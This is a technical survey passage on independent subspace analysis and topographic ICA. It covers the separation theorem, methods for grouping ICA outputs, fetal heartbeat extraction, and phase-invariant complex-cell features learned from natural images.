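The separation principle is the idea that the subspace problem can be solved by running ordinary ICA and then grouping the components. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2012), in *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*, call it one of the field's most fundamental conjectures. They say that the best solvers of the time were based on it, but that it had been rigorously proved only for some types of distribution.

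The proof is in Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz's *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006). It concerns ICA in the form that minimises the mutual information between outputs, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent. For white data, this amounts to minimising the sum of the outputs' entropies H(y_i), where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The theorem requires each block to have perpendicular axes, with coordinates u_1, …, u_d, such that for all weights w_i whose squares add up to 1,

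H(w_1u_1 + … + w_du_d) ≥ w_1² H(u_1) + … + w_d² H(u_d).

Roughly, a mixture of sources from one block must be no more concentrated than the sources are on average. Independent variables always satisfy this condition, by the entropy power inequality, so it holds automatically between blocks and the theorem has to assume it only within them. With the sources taken along these axes, the condition gives H(y_i) ≥ Σ_j W_ij² H(s_j) for every output of a rotation W. Summing over the outputs gives ΣH(y_i) ≥ ΣH(s_j), because the squares in each column of W sum to 1. No rotation therefore has a lower total entropy than the sources themselves, so they are among the minima of the ICA cost.

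Spherical blocks satisfy the condition with equality, since all their projections have the same distribution. Pairs also satisfy the condition if their density is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation or if they meet Takano's criterion for weak dependence. The blocks may have different sizes.

The earlier parabola pair, in which s_1 is Gaussian and s_2 = (s_1² − 1)/√2, does not meet the condition. The entropies of s_1 and s_2 are about 1.42 and 0.44, so a mixture with equal weights would need an entropy of at least 0.93, but it has only about 0.52. Other axes in the plane also fail, because s_2 has the lowest entropy of any direction and would become a mixture of two directions with higher entropy, which the condition forbids.

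With some versions of ICA, the method does fail on this pair, although violating a sufficient condition doesn't by itself guarantee failure. One example is FastICA run on two independent copies of the parabola pair, with kurtosis as its measure and one direction extracted at a time. The two curved coordinates have kurtosis 12, the largest of any direction, so they come out first. This leaves two independent Gaussian variables, one from each pair. Every rotation of these has zero kurtosis, so FastICA returns an arbitrary mixture of them. Each of the last two outputs then depends on both pairs, and grouping puts all four outputs in one block. JADE can avoid this failure because its slices include κ_1122, which links each Gaussian coordinate to its own partner.

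Even where the principle holds, the two-step method may waste information. Lahat derived formulas for the mean square error of methods that use only covariances, and proved that fitting a one-dimensional model and then clustering is less accurate than fitting the correct blocks from the start. Lahat also warns that a whitening matrix estimated from finite data is slightly wrong, and that no later rotation can correct it. Tichavsky and Koldovsky, in *Algorithms for Nonorthogonal Approximate Joint Block-Diagonalization*, offer three algorithms that search for the blocks directly, without restricting the answer to a rotation.

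In a series of computer experiments, however, general subspace solvers did no better than ICA plus a search for the best permutation, and sometimes did worse, which prompted Szabó and colleagues to look for a theorem. This doesn't really conflict with Lahat's result, which compares the accuracy of the two models when each reaches its optimum. A working solver also has to find the optimum, and that may be harder with multidimensional blocks.

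### Grouping the outputs

There are 115,975 ways to partition ten outputs, and the number grows so quickly with more outputs that trying them all soon becomes impossible. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) avoids the search by grouping outputs that depend on each other. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they measure dependence.

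Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, use mutual information both to separate the components and to group them. Their algorithm, MILCA, estimates mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points and rotates pairs of axes to minimise it. The simplest way to group the outputs is to link any two whose mutual information exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a block.

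They prefer to build a tree of clusters. The algorithm merges the two most dependent outputs, treats them as one two-dimensional variable, recomputes the dependences and repeats until one cluster is left. Mutual information suits this procedure because it splits exactly across levels:

I(X, Y, Z) = I((X, Y), Z) + I(X, Y)

Large clusters tend to share more information because they are large, so the algorithm divides the shared information by the number of outputs involved. The user decides where to cut the tree after seeing it.

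MILCA also checks the axes themselves by rotating a pair of outputs and measuring how much their mutual information changes. Stögbauer and colleagues tried this on a mixture of seven signals: a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, two Gaussian noises, two speech recordings and a uniform noise. The sine and cosine were strongly dependent at every angle, so they form a block without preferred axes. The two Gaussians were independent at every angle. For the speech and the uniform noise, dependence was near zero at the chosen angle and clearly higher at other angles, which marks them as reliable single sources.

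Pairwise measures can miss a block. Let s_1 and s_2 be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let s_3 = s_1s_2. Every pair is independent, but any two of the sources determine the third, so the three form one irreducible block. A method that links dependent pairs would return three separate sources. Subspace-JADE would too, because all the fourth-order cumulants between these sources are zero. The dependence appears in the third-order cumulant, κ_123 = 1.

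Bach and Jordan's tree-dependent components would have the same trouble with the coins. According to Theis, their method looks for a transformation that turns the sources into a forest, a set of separate trees. Sources in different trees are independent, and dependence within a tree runs along its branches. Fitting such a model requires only the joint distributions of neighbouring pairs, which are much easier to estimate than the density of a large block. Unlike subspace-JADE and MILCA, however, the method makes an assumption about the dependence inside each block.

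*Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices* (Nordhausen and Oja, 2011) replaces the many cumulant slices with three scatter matrices, which are generalised covariance matrices that change under linear transformations in the same way as the ordinary one. The ICA step turns one of them into the identity and makes another diagonal. The third shows which outputs belong to the same subspace.

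Nordhausen and Oja tried this on 1,000 samples of an exponential source and two pairs of sources shaped like the Greek letters μ and Λ. With the ordinary covariance and a matrix of fourth moments, the ICA step separated the pairs badly. A third matrix based on ranks then had its largest correlation, 0.16, between outputs from different letters, while one based on upper quartiles linked the right outputs, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.20. With two robust scatter matrices, the ICA step worked much better, and both choices of third matrix then showed the correct blocks. Nordhausen and Oja conclude that no single combination of three matrices is best and advise trying several. Their procedure doesn't yet choose the block sizes automatically.

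### The heartbeats of a mother and her fetus

Electrodes on a pregnant woman's skin record signals from both her heart and the fetus's, and doctors want to separate the weak fetal signal from the mother's much stronger one. The hearts beat independently, but each can produce several dependent signals. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction by Blind Source Subspace Separation*, explain that at some distance the mother's heart acts approximately like the rotating dipole mentioned earlier, which has three coordinates. The fetal signal may not have three dimensions, and the number changes during pregnancy.

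The data were five seconds of recordings from eight electrodes, five on the abdomen and three farther from the fetus. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance matrix, gave two clear maternal signals but left the rest of the mother's heartbeat mixed with noise and the fetal signal. ICA recovered a full three-dimensional maternal subspace and two fetal signals. One other output drifted slowly, possibly because of breathing.

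Stögbauer and colleagues applied MILCA to what appears to be the same recording. They identified by eye two outputs dominated by the mother, one dominated by the fetus, and some noisier outputs with traces of a heartbeat. Their cluster tree grouped five outputs with the mother and two with the fetus, though they consider one of the five debatable. Cardoso had also illustrated multidimensional ICA with heart recordings, using smaller blocks.

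| Analysis | Mother's block | Fetus's block |
|---|---|---|
| Cardoso | 2 | 1 |
| De Lathauwer and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| Stögbauer and colleagues, by eye | 2 | 1 |
| Stögbauer and colleagues, cluster tree | 5 | 2 |

In all these studies, the mother's heartbeat needs more than one dimension, but the number differs. Stögbauer and colleagues expected at least three signals from each heart, because a chaotic system in continuous time has at least three degrees of freedom. They attribute the missing signals to the assumption that the electrodes record an instantaneous mixture. When they added delayed copies of the recordings, MILCA produced 24 outputs with two large clusters, one for each heart, and a much cleaner fetal signal. The blocks were larger than before because delayed copies of a heartbeat depend on each other. Extracting the fetal heartbeat depends less on the exact block sizes than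 on keeping the two hearts separate.

### Where to put the threshold

Estimated dependence is never exactly zero, even between independent sources. For two independent, roughly Gaussian outputs of unit variance, the estimated energy covariance has a standard error of about 2/√N, where N is the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.02, and a threshold of two standard errors, 0.04, links about 5% of independent pairs by chance.

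That rate is tolerable for a few outputs but not for many. Ten outputs have 45 pairs, so we would expect about two false links, each of which can merge two blocks. A hundred outputs have 4,950 pairs, so we would expect nearly 250 false links, about five per output, which is enough to join almost everything into one block. Making even one false link unlikely would require raising the threshold to about 0.09, which would miss many real but weaker dependences. Analysing fewer variables at a time also reduces the number of false links. *Local Causal Discovery with Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2024) builds on independent subspace analysis and presents a method that needs only a target variable's Markov blanket, the set of variables that together contain all the information the rest of the data has about the target.

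More data doesn't remove the problem. If the sources share a slight fluctuation in scale, as in the earlier example, a significance test will link every pair once there is enough data, which puts all the sources in a single block. Avoiding this requires a threshold on the strength of the dependence rather than on its significance.

Some methods choose the cut-off from the data. *Mean Independent Component Analysis for Multivariate Time Series* (2025) ranks all pairs by the strength of their dependence and sets the cut-off using the ratios between successive values. Pairs above the cut-off are linked, and connected outputs form a group. This should work well if there is a clear gap between real and spurious dependence, and less well if the values decline gradually.

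Another option is to compare complete block structures. The brain-imaging method in *Multimodal subspace independent vector analysis effectively captures latent relationships between brain structure and function* fits five candidate structures and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It always selected the correct structure in synthetic data, and it selected the same candidate for two large imaging datasets. However, it can't find a structure that isn't among the candidates.

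### Larger problems

The memory needed for fourth-order cumulants grows quickly with the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the tensor has about 42 billion distinct entries, which need about 335 gigabytes at eight bytes each. ICA followed by pairwise grouping examines only 499,500 pairs, so it is more practical for data on the scale of a language model's activations.

Recent work has made the matrix step faster. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) explains the main trick. An algorithm adds the matrices up with random weights and diagonalises the sum, instead of working through them all. If the matrices share eigenvectors, the sum has them too. Real matrices contain errors and share eigenvectors only approximately, a case that He and Kressner's analysis of the trick also covers.

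The trick also works for blocks. A random sum of block-diagonal matrices is block diagonal, so unless two eigenvalues coincide, each of its eigenvectors lies inside one block. With exact matrices, computing the eigenvectors once and grouping them therefore finds the subspaces. Noise can mix eigenvectors from different blocks when their eigenvalues are close. *A randomized algorithm for simultaneously diagonalizing symmetric matrices by congruence* (2024) recommends using the random sum as a starting point for a conventional optimiser. This combination outperformed existing solvers, sometimes by a large margin.

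*Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) also diagonalises first and then permutes, and cites an argument by Gutch and Theis that for symmetric matrices the result is also an optimal block diagonalisation. Purely algebraic methods, such as the one in *Simultaneous block diagonalization of a set of symmetric matrices via congruence* (2025), can solve small exact examples by hand but have more difficulty with noise. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) shows that noise generally reduces the space of matrices used to identify the blocks to multiples of the identity, which contain no information about the blocks. The remedy is to accept approximate solutions, which again requires a tolerance.

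## What do independent subspaces of natural images represent?

Subspace-JADE and MILCA estimate the block sizes from the data and assume little about the dependence inside a block. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) instead assumes that every block has the same size and that a block's density depends only on the combined strength of its sources. Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied this model to photographs and found blocks that behave much like complex cells in the visual cortex.

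Ordinary ICA of photographs gives a filter for each source, which is a set of pixel weights, and the source's value is the weighted sum of the pixels. Most of the filters resemble Gabor functions, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. The output of such a filter depends on phase, meaning where the stripes in the image fall relative to those in the filter. If the stripes in the image move by half a cycle, light and dark swap places and the output changes sign. Simple cells in the visual cortex also depend on phase, but complex cells respond to stripes of the right orientation and spacing at any phase. A single linear filter can't do that, because its output passes through zero as the stripes move and it changes sign.

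### Sparse lengths

Let z be a whitened image patch and let the filters w_i be orthonormal, so that s_i = w_i·z. The length of block j is the square root of its total energy:

e_j = √(Σ s_i²), with the sum over the sources in block j

The log-likelihood of a set of patches, indexed by t, is then

log L = Σ_t Σ_j h(e_j(t)²) + constant

where h is the logarithm of a block's density, written as a function of the squared length. A typical choice, up to constants, is h(u) = −√u. It makes the lengths sparse, so that most are near zero and a few are large.

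Because the filters are orthonormal, the squared lengths in a patch add up to the squared length of z. The likelihood depends only on how the blocks share this total. Suppose two filters each have energy 2 in some patch. In separate blocks, their lengths add up to √2 + √2, or about 2.83. In the same block, they give a single length of √4 = 2, which has a higher likelihood. Filters that tend to be active together therefore end up in the same block. If h were linear, which is the Gaussian case, the grouping would make no difference and the data could not determine any subspaces.

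Gradient ascent can maximise this likelihood. It starts from random orthonormal filters and assigns them permanently to blocks by number, so with blocks of four, filters 1 to 4 form the first block. With h(u) = −√u, each step moves w_i by a small multiple of −Σ_t (s_i/e_j) z, where j is the block that contains filter i, and then makes the filters orthonormal again.

### Why a block has no axes

For a pair of sources with unit variance, this choice of h gives the density

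p(s_1, s_2) = (3/2π) exp(−√3 √(s_1² + s_2²))

(Hyvärinen and colleagues print the constant as 2/(3π), but the density would then integrate to 4/9 rather than 1.) The two sources are uncorrelated, but their energies have a covariance of 2/3.

The density is spherical, since it depends only on the length. Rotating the two filters can give, for example, the pair 0.8w_1 + 0.6w_2 and −0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2. A patch with outputs of 2 and 1 then has outputs of 2.2 and −0.4, but the sum of squares is still 5, since 4 + 1 = 4.84 + 0.16. The sum stays the same for every patch and every angle, so the likelihood is equal for all rotated pairs. If the model is right, the kurtosis is also 2 in every direction in the plane, so FastICA can't find axes either.

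The data determine each subspace and the length of each patch's projection onto it, but not the axes within it. For a four-dimensional subspace, this leaves six rotation angles undetermined. In real data, the distribution within a subspace may not be exactly spherical, in which case another method could find preferred axes. The ISA likelihood would still not depend on them, because it uses only the projection lengths.

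### The blocks found in photographs

In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used 16-by-16-pixel patches from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They removed the average brightness of each patch, reduced the data to 160 dimensions and divided these into 40 blocks of four. The four filters in a block lay close together and had roughly the same orientation and frequency (the number of stripes per unit of distance), but their phases were very different.

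Two filters already show how a phase-invariant length can arise. As a grating of the right orientation and frequency drifts past, its phase β changes, and the filter outputs follow sine waves. If the filters are a quarter of a cycle apart and equally strong, the outputs are a cos β and a sin β, and the length is

√(a² cos² β + a² sin² β) = a

which doesn't depend on β. Rotating the pair by an angle α gives a cos(β − α) and a sin(β − α), the outputs of two filters with their stripes shifted. Any such pair would do equally well, so the particular phases in a published picture of the filters are an accident of the starting point. The orientation and frequency are the same for all of them. Hyvärinen and Hoyer used four dimensions instead of two because this greatly increases the tolerance to shifts in position.

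In a larger experiment, Hyvärinen and colleagues took the patches they used for ICA, reduced them to 256 dimensions and fitted 64 blocks of four. They first divided each patch by a measure of its overall contrast, to reduce the energy correlations that shared lighting causes. The lengths of the ten sparsest blocks responded selectively to orientation and frequency. They were less selective for phase, and some hardly depended on it.

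Phase invariance alone would be weak evidence that the model has learned something about natural images. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that even filters with random weights can produce it. Each filter's output follows a sine wave as the grating drifts, and the squares of several sine waves with different phases often have a nearly constant sum. But random filters aren't strongly selective for both orientation and frequency.

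A block could also have been invariant to orientation instead of phase. For example, the two partial derivatives of a round Gaussian bump are edge detectors, one for vertical and one for horizontal edges. Adding them with weights cos α and sin α gives the same detector rotated by α. A block spanned by this pair would represent an edge of any orientation, and the position inside the block would give the orientation. The model allows such blocks, but the features in the blocks learned from photographs vary in phase, apparently because a feature's phase variants fit the dependences in photographs better than its rotations do.

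The invariance holds only for small shifts. Changing the phase moves the stripes slightly, perpendicular to their direction, and a small feature that moves further leaves the area covered by the filters, so the length drops to zero. Still, Hyvärinen and Hoyer obtained this invariance from patches taken at random places, whereas some earlier explanations of complex cells needed image sequences, in which the same feature appears at slightly different positions in successive frames.

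The photographs don't fit the model perfectly. If the blocks were independent, energy correlations between them would be zero. The measured correlations were much weaker between blocks than within them, but they were not zero.

### Presence and variant

In a spherical block, length and direction are independent, so knowing that a feature is strong tells us nothing about which version of it appears. For a block of phase variants, the length indicates how strongly an edge or stripe of a certain orientation and width is present. The direction indicates the variant, for example whether the light side of an edge is on the left or the right. With 64 blocks of four, 64 of the 256 numbers are lengths, and the other 192 describe directions. (Circular features in language models, such as those for the days of the week, invite a similar reading.)

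Hyvärinen and colleagues also generated artificial images by taking the lengths from real patches and choosing the directions at random. The results looked much like images generated with ordinary ICA, so the invariance brought no visible improvement.

The length is only a rough measure of presence, since it also grows with contrast. A faint edge that fits the block well can give the same length as a strong edge that fits it badly. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* (Berkes, Turner and Sahani, 2009) separates presence from contrast more explicitly. Each feature in its model has an on-off variable for whether it is present and a vector of continuous attributes for its appearance, which cover both phase and contrast.

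The model was trained on video from a camera on the head of a cat exploring outdoors. As a suitable grating drifted past, the estimated probability that the feature was present quickly rose towards 1 and stayed there, while the attributes oscillated. A standard test for real cells divides the size of the oscillation in a cell's response by its average response. Simple cells score above 1 and complex cells below 1. The model's presence variables scored at most 0.28 and its attributes at least 1.45.

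In the usual account, complex cells sum the squared outputs of simple cells, which discards phase information. Berkes and colleagues instead treat the two kinds of cell as parallel populations, with complex cells representing a feature's presence and simple cells representing its appearance. Unlike the usual account, their model predicts that artificially stimulating a complex cell should also activate the simple cells that describe its feature.

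Complex cells may not show every kind of invariance found in visual cortex, though. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields. These neurons respond to a fine texture in one part even when it shifts, but they need a fixed coarse pattern in the other. The length of an image's projection onto a subspace doesn't capture this division, because it treats all directions in the subspace alike.

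### How large should a block be?

The choice of four was a convenience, and attempts to estimate the subspace size have given very different answers. Hyvärinen and colleagues report the maximum likelihood for patches of 24 by 24 pixels with block sizes from 1 (ordinary ICA) to 256. The likelihood rose with block size up to a peak at 32, so the subspace model fitted better than ICA. But they warn against taking the peak's location too seriously, since it depended a lot on how they corrected for contrast. This may be because imperfect correction leaves a shared scale factor in the data, which large blocks can capture.

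Berkes and colleagues started with 30 features of six dimensions each and used a Bayesian method that removes dimensions the data don't support. Most features kept two to four dimensions. When they shuffled the video frames and fitted the model again, it removed some features entirely, but most of the others kept all six dimensions. The filters within a feature were also less similar in frequency, and the fit was worse. So the estimated number of dimensions depends on whether the model can use the order of the frames, as well as on the images.

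### Learning which filters to pool

A fixed size is only part of what the model imposes. Each filter belongs to exactly one block and contributes to its length with the same weight as the others. Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, learned these weights as well. Their density is

log p(z) = −Σ_k √(Σ_i V_ki (w_i·z)² + 1) − log Z

where V_ki ≥ 0 is the weight of filter i in pool k. In the fixed model, V_ki is 1 for the filters in a block and 0 for the rest, up to scaling.

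The difficulty is Z, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. It changes with V, and no simple formula gives its value. Leaving it out doesn't work, because the first term is largest when every weight is zero. Score matching avoids Z by using only derivatives of log p with respect to the data. If ψ_i is the derivative with respect to z_i, the method minimises the average of

Σ_i (∂ψ_i/∂z_i + ½ψ_i²)

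For a single Gaussian variable with mean zero and unknown variance v, ψ = −z/v, so the quantity to minimise is −1/v + E(z²)/(2v²). The minimum is at v = E(z²), the correct variance, and the calculation doesn't use the normalising constant.

Köster and Hyvärinen first tested this on 5,000 artificial samples with seven blocks of three sources. The best version of the algorithm recovered the blocks but not the axes inside them, as expected for spherical blocks. They then used 20,000 image patches, reduced to 120 dimensions, and learned 120 filters and 120 pools. More than 10,000 of the 14,400 weights were close to zero. Each pool combined a few filters with similar orientation, frequency and position but different phases. So the grouping that Hyvärinen and Hoyer had imposed also appeared when the algorithm learned the weights from the data. Speech gave similar results, with pools of as few as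 three filters.

Learning the two layers together also changed the filters. When Köster and Hyvärinen learned the filters first and then only the pooling, the responses of the most phase-invariant tenth of the pools still varied by 40% with phase. When they learned both together, this variation almost disappeared, and selectivity for orientation, frequency and position broadened only slightly. This is a reason for caution about running ICA first and grouping its outputs afterwards, at least for photographs, because the subspaces can change when the grouping influences the filters. However, an earlier study of a similar model found that the order of learning made little difference.

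Köster and Hyvärinen still made some important choices by hand. They squared the filter outputs, prohibited negative weights and fixed the sum of the weights in each pool. Fixing the sum of the squared weights instead produced two populations of pools, one of which combined many more filters than the other. If negative weights were allowed and the nonlinear functions were different, the model could learn products of Gabor filters, which did not resemble complex cells.

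Squaring is particularly hard to replace. In *Learning Visual Spatial Pooling by Strong PCA Dimension Reduction*, Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2016) wanted simple cells whose outputs can't be negative, since neurons don't naturally turn a strong negative input into a strong positive response. But if the subspace model sets negative outputs to zero instead of squaring them, it can achieve sparsity by learning meaningless filters whose outputs, before being set to zero, are negative most of the time.

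They therefore used a simpler method, setting the negative outputs of 192 ICA filters to zero and applying principal component analysis to the results. They kept only the 24 strongest components and transformed back, which replaced each output with a weighted sum of outputs from nearby filters with similar orientations. All the resulting units passed the standard test for complex cells, although few were completely insensitive to phase. Taking absolute values instead of setting negative outputs to zero made the units almost completely insensitive to phase. Since principal component analysis, which uses only covariances, can produce responses like those of complex cells, such responses don't show that the visual cortex performs independent subspace analysis.

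Even learned pools may miss dependences over longer distances. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) describe hand-specified groups as too rigid. Their model instead learns a separate interaction for every pair of image features. When trained to remove noise from photographs, it learns strong positive links between features at different positions whose orientations line up along a shared axis, like pieces of one contour. With these links, it removes noise far better than a standard model with independent features.

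Separate blocks don't suit a long contour. Each piece of the contour is linked mainly to the next few, so keeping every linked pair together would put the whole contour in one block, including pieces that are only weakly related. Overlapping groups avoid this, and topographic ICA uses them to arrange the sources on a line or grid.

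## How does topographic ICA turn dependence into an order?

In topographic ICA, each source has its own neighbourhood. Because the neighbourhoods overlap, dependence can fade gradually with distance, so a source's position reflects how strongly it depends on the others.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer first wrote the model as a likelihood with overlapping subspaces. In 2001, Hyvärinen and colleagues described how such sources could arise.

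### Neighbours share the causes of their variance

The model starts from hidden variables u_k, one for each position on the line or grid. They are non-negative and independent of each other. The neighbourhood function h(i, k) is a fixed table that says how strongly u_k affects source i. On a line, a simple choice is h(i, k) = 1 if i and k are at most m positions apart, and 0 otherwise. The scales and the sources are then

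σ_i = φ(Σ_k h(i, k) u_k)

s_i = σ_i z_i

where φ is a monotonic function and the z_i are independent of each other and of the u_k, with mean zero and unit variance. The observations are x = As, as in ordinary ICA.

When six sources are arranged on a ring, source 6 is next to source 1. If m = 1, the scale of source 2 depends on u_1, u_2 and u_3, and the scale of source 3 depends on u_2, u_3 and u_4. A large u_2 or u_3 therefore changes both scales.

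All the sources are uncorrelated, because the z_i are independent of everything else and have mean zero. Two sources are independent if no u_k affects both. On the ring, this holds for opposite sources, such as 1 and 4. Sources 1 and 3 are not neighbours, since h(1, 3) = 0, but they are dependent because u_2 affects both. On a long line, sources are independent if they are at least 2m + 1 positions apart.

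As with a single shared scale, the covariance of the energies is cov(s_i², s_j²) = cov(σ_i², σ_j²). Suppose φ is the square root, so that σ_i² is the sum of three hidden variables, and each u_k has an exponential distribution with mean 1/3 and variance 1/9. Adjacent sources share two hidden variables, so their energies have covariance 2/9. The covariance falls to 1/9 for sources two steps apart, which share one variable, and to zero for opposite sources, which share none.

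For other choices of φ, Hyvärinen and colleagues only conjecture that neighbours have positive energy covariance. They show that the sums inside φ have positive covariance and argue that a monotonic function should keep it positive.

On a ring with equal weights and identically distributed u_k, σ_i² and σ_j² are independent and have the same expected value once we know the hidden variables that the two sources share. Their covariance is therefore the variance of that expected value. If φ is strictly monotonic and the variances are finite, this covariance is positive and grows with the number of shared variables. For unequal weights, Harris's inequality at least rules out a negative covariance, because two functions that both increase, or both decrease, in every one of a set of independent variables can't be negatively correlated.

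### Why the likelihood needs an approximation

To compute the density of the sources, we have to average over all the values that the hidden variables could have taken:

p(s) = ∫ Π_i [p_z(s_i/σ_i)/σ_i] Π_k p_u(u_k) du_1 … du_n

Each σ_i contains several of the u_k, and each u_k enters several of the σ_i, so this n-dimensional integral does not split into smaller ones. Fitting the model would require evaluating the integral for every observation each time the filters change. Monte Carlo methods could estimate it, but they would take a lot of computation.

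Hyvärinen and colleagues simplify the algebra by making the z_i Gaussian and setting φ(y) = y^(−1/2), so that 1/σ_i² = Σ_k h(i, k) u_k. With this φ, a large u_k lowers the variances in its neighbourhood instead of raising them, but the variances of neighbouring sources still rise and fall together. Gaussian z_i also make every source sparse, with a kurtosis of 3 var(σ_i²) when its variance is one. The model therefore cannot represent sources with negative kurtosis, such as uniform ones.

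Given the hidden variables, the density of s is now a constant times

exp(−½ Σ_k u_k ℓ_k) Π_i √(Σ_k h(i, k) u_k), where ℓ_k = Σ_i h(i, k) s_i²

The quantity ℓ_k is the local energy around position k. The exponential splits into one factor for each u_k, and only the square roots still tie the hidden variables together. The approximation keeps just one term in each root, replacing √(Σ_k h(i, k) u_k) with √(h(i, i) u_i). Since every dropped term is non-negative, this can only make the density smaller. The integral now splits into n one-dimensional integrals, and the result is a lower bound on the likelihood:

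log L ≥ Σ_t Σ_k G(ℓ_k(t)) + constant

Here t indexes the observations and G is the logarithm of the one-dimensional integral. The data are white and the filters orthonormal, so the usual determinant term is zero.

The bound can be loose. If a neighbourhood has nine members and all the u_k are equal, the shortened root is a third of the true one. A constant factor would not matter, but the gap varies with the hidden variables, so the filters that maximise the bound need not maximise the likelihood. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

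If the u_k are squares of standard Gaussian variables, the integral has the exact solution G(y) = −log(1 + y) plus a constant. A common alternative is G(y) = −√(ε + y), with a small ε for numerical stability, which is nearly the function used for independent subspaces. A third option, G(y) = y², uses only fourth-order statistics. In simulations with sparse data, almost any convex G seems to work.

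### Why co-active sources end up side by side

In the ring of six, again with G(y) = −√y, suppose two sources have energy 1 in some observation and the rest have energy 0. If the two are adjacent, the local energies around the ring are 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and they contribute −(2 + 2√2), or about −4.83, to the log-likelihood. If the two are two steps apart, the contribution is about −5.41. If they are opposite each other, all six local energies are 1 and the contribution is −6. The likelihood is therefore highest when sources that are often active together are close together, and it falls with each step between them.

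The algorithm climbs this likelihood by gradient ascent. For whitened data x and s_i = w_i·x, each step moves filter w_i by a small multiple of

E(r_i s_i x), where r_i = Σ_k h(i, k) g(ℓ_k)

and g is the derivative of G. The filters are then made orthonormal again. If r_i were constant, the step would do nothing, because E(s_i x) equals w_i for white data. But for G(y) = −√y, r_i is negative and largest in size when the neighbourhood is quiet. Each step therefore reduces the output of filter i mainly on observations where its neighbours are silent.

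Ordinary ICA and the independent subspace model are special cases of topographic ICA. If each neighbourhood contains only the source itself, the scales are independent, every local energy is a single s_k², and the model is ordinary ICA with sparse sources. If h(i, k) is 1 within fixed, separate groups and 0 between them, all the sources in a group share one scale. With Gaussian z_i, each group is then spherical, which gives the independent subspace model. Each group's energy appears in the sum over k once for each of its members, but this doesn't change the best filters if all the groups are the same size.

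Most other maps, such as the self-organising map, put vectors close together on the grid if they are close in the data space. Distance cannot order ICA filters on whitened data, because they are all perpendicular and equally far apart. Hyvärinen and Hoyer point out that energy correlations still can.

### Tests on artificial data, photographs and brain recordings

To check the approximation, Hyvärinen and colleagues generated 20 sources on a ring and mixed them with a random matrix. The weights in h formed a smooth bump over at least 13 positions, so every pair of sources shared some hidden variables. Using the same h, the algorithm recovered all the sources from several random starting points and kept neighbours next to each other. The other choices of G gave similar results. When the algorithm used a smaller neighbourhood than the one that generated the data, it ordered the sources within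 patches but not around the whole ring. A somewhat larger neighbourhood unexpectedly improved convergence.

The experiment on photographs used 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reduced to 160 dimensions, and arranged the sources on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The filters looked like those of ordinary ICA, but neighbours on the grid now had similar positions, orientations or frequencies, while their phases differed widely. The layout also depended on the neighbourhood function h. Frequency was important to the arrangement with 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, but orientation and position became the main influences with 5 by 5 neighbourhoods, which also produced longer features. A cross-shaped neighbourhood of five units was too small and gave only a weak order. Using G(y) = y² gave poor results, as kurtosis-based methods often do on images.

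Each neighbourhood also behaves much like an independent subspace. In a larger experiment with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and a 25 by 25 grid of sources, the local energy usually stayed above half its maximum as the phase of a stimulus changed, unlike the responses of single filters. Neighbourhoods were about as selective for orientation as single filters.

Imposing a layout made the sources only slightly less independent. Their total non-Gaussianity, which measures how independent an uncorrelated set is, differed by about 2% between topographic and ordinary ICA, compared with about 50% between ordinary ICA and principal component analysis.

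The last test used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. During two minutes of recording with 122 channels, the subject blinked, moved their eyes from side to side and clenched their teeth for 20 seconds. After the data were reduced to 20 dimensions, topographic ICA with components arranged in a ring found largely the same signals as ordinary ICA had found earlier. Seven signals from the biting muscles were now next to each other, sorted by the side of the head they came from. The signals from blinks and eye movements were also adjacent.

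The subject's heartbeat and a digital watch that lay a metre from the device were also neighbours on the map. This was a coincidence, and it did not recur consistently when the algorithm started from other random values. The muscle cluster appeared practically every time, and the eye cluster quite often, so repeating the estimation is an easy way to find out which parts of a map to believe.

### Which orders are equivalent?

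Even a perfect method can't recover every detail of the layout. Suppose that all the u_k have the same density and all the z_i do too. Turning the ring of six by one position leaves each source with the same two neighbours, and the likelihood doesn't change. The ring can be turned in six ways and read in two directions, so 12 of the 720 possible orders are equivalent. The signs of the sources are also undetermined, because the likelihood depends only on their squares. This leaves 12 × 2⁶ = 768 equivalent signed permutations, compared with 46,080 for ordinary ICA.

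The number of equivalent orders depends on the whole neighbourhood function:

| Layout of six sources | Equivalent orders, out of 720 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ICA, no neighbours | 720 |
| Three separate pairs | 48 |
| Ring, one neighbour on each side | 12 |
| Open row, one neighbour on each side | 2 |
| Ring, two neighbours on each side | 720 |

An open row can only be reversed, because the components at its two ends must stay at the ends. The separate pairs can be reordered, and the members of each pair can be swapped. If the pairs are spherical, the axes within each pair can also be rotated freely.

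In the last row of the table, each scale depends on five of the six hidden variables, and every source shares the same amount with the rest. The layout is defined in the table h but can't be recovered from the data. On large grids, the ambiguity is small relative to the number of possible orders. For 25 by 25 sources on a torus, there are 625 shifts, each with eight rotations and reflections, so 5,000 of the 625 factorial orders are equivalent.

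### Is the order identifiable?

Counting symmetries shows only that certain orders can't be told apart. To prove that the order is identifiable, one would have to show that no *other* order or mixing matrix gives the same distribution.

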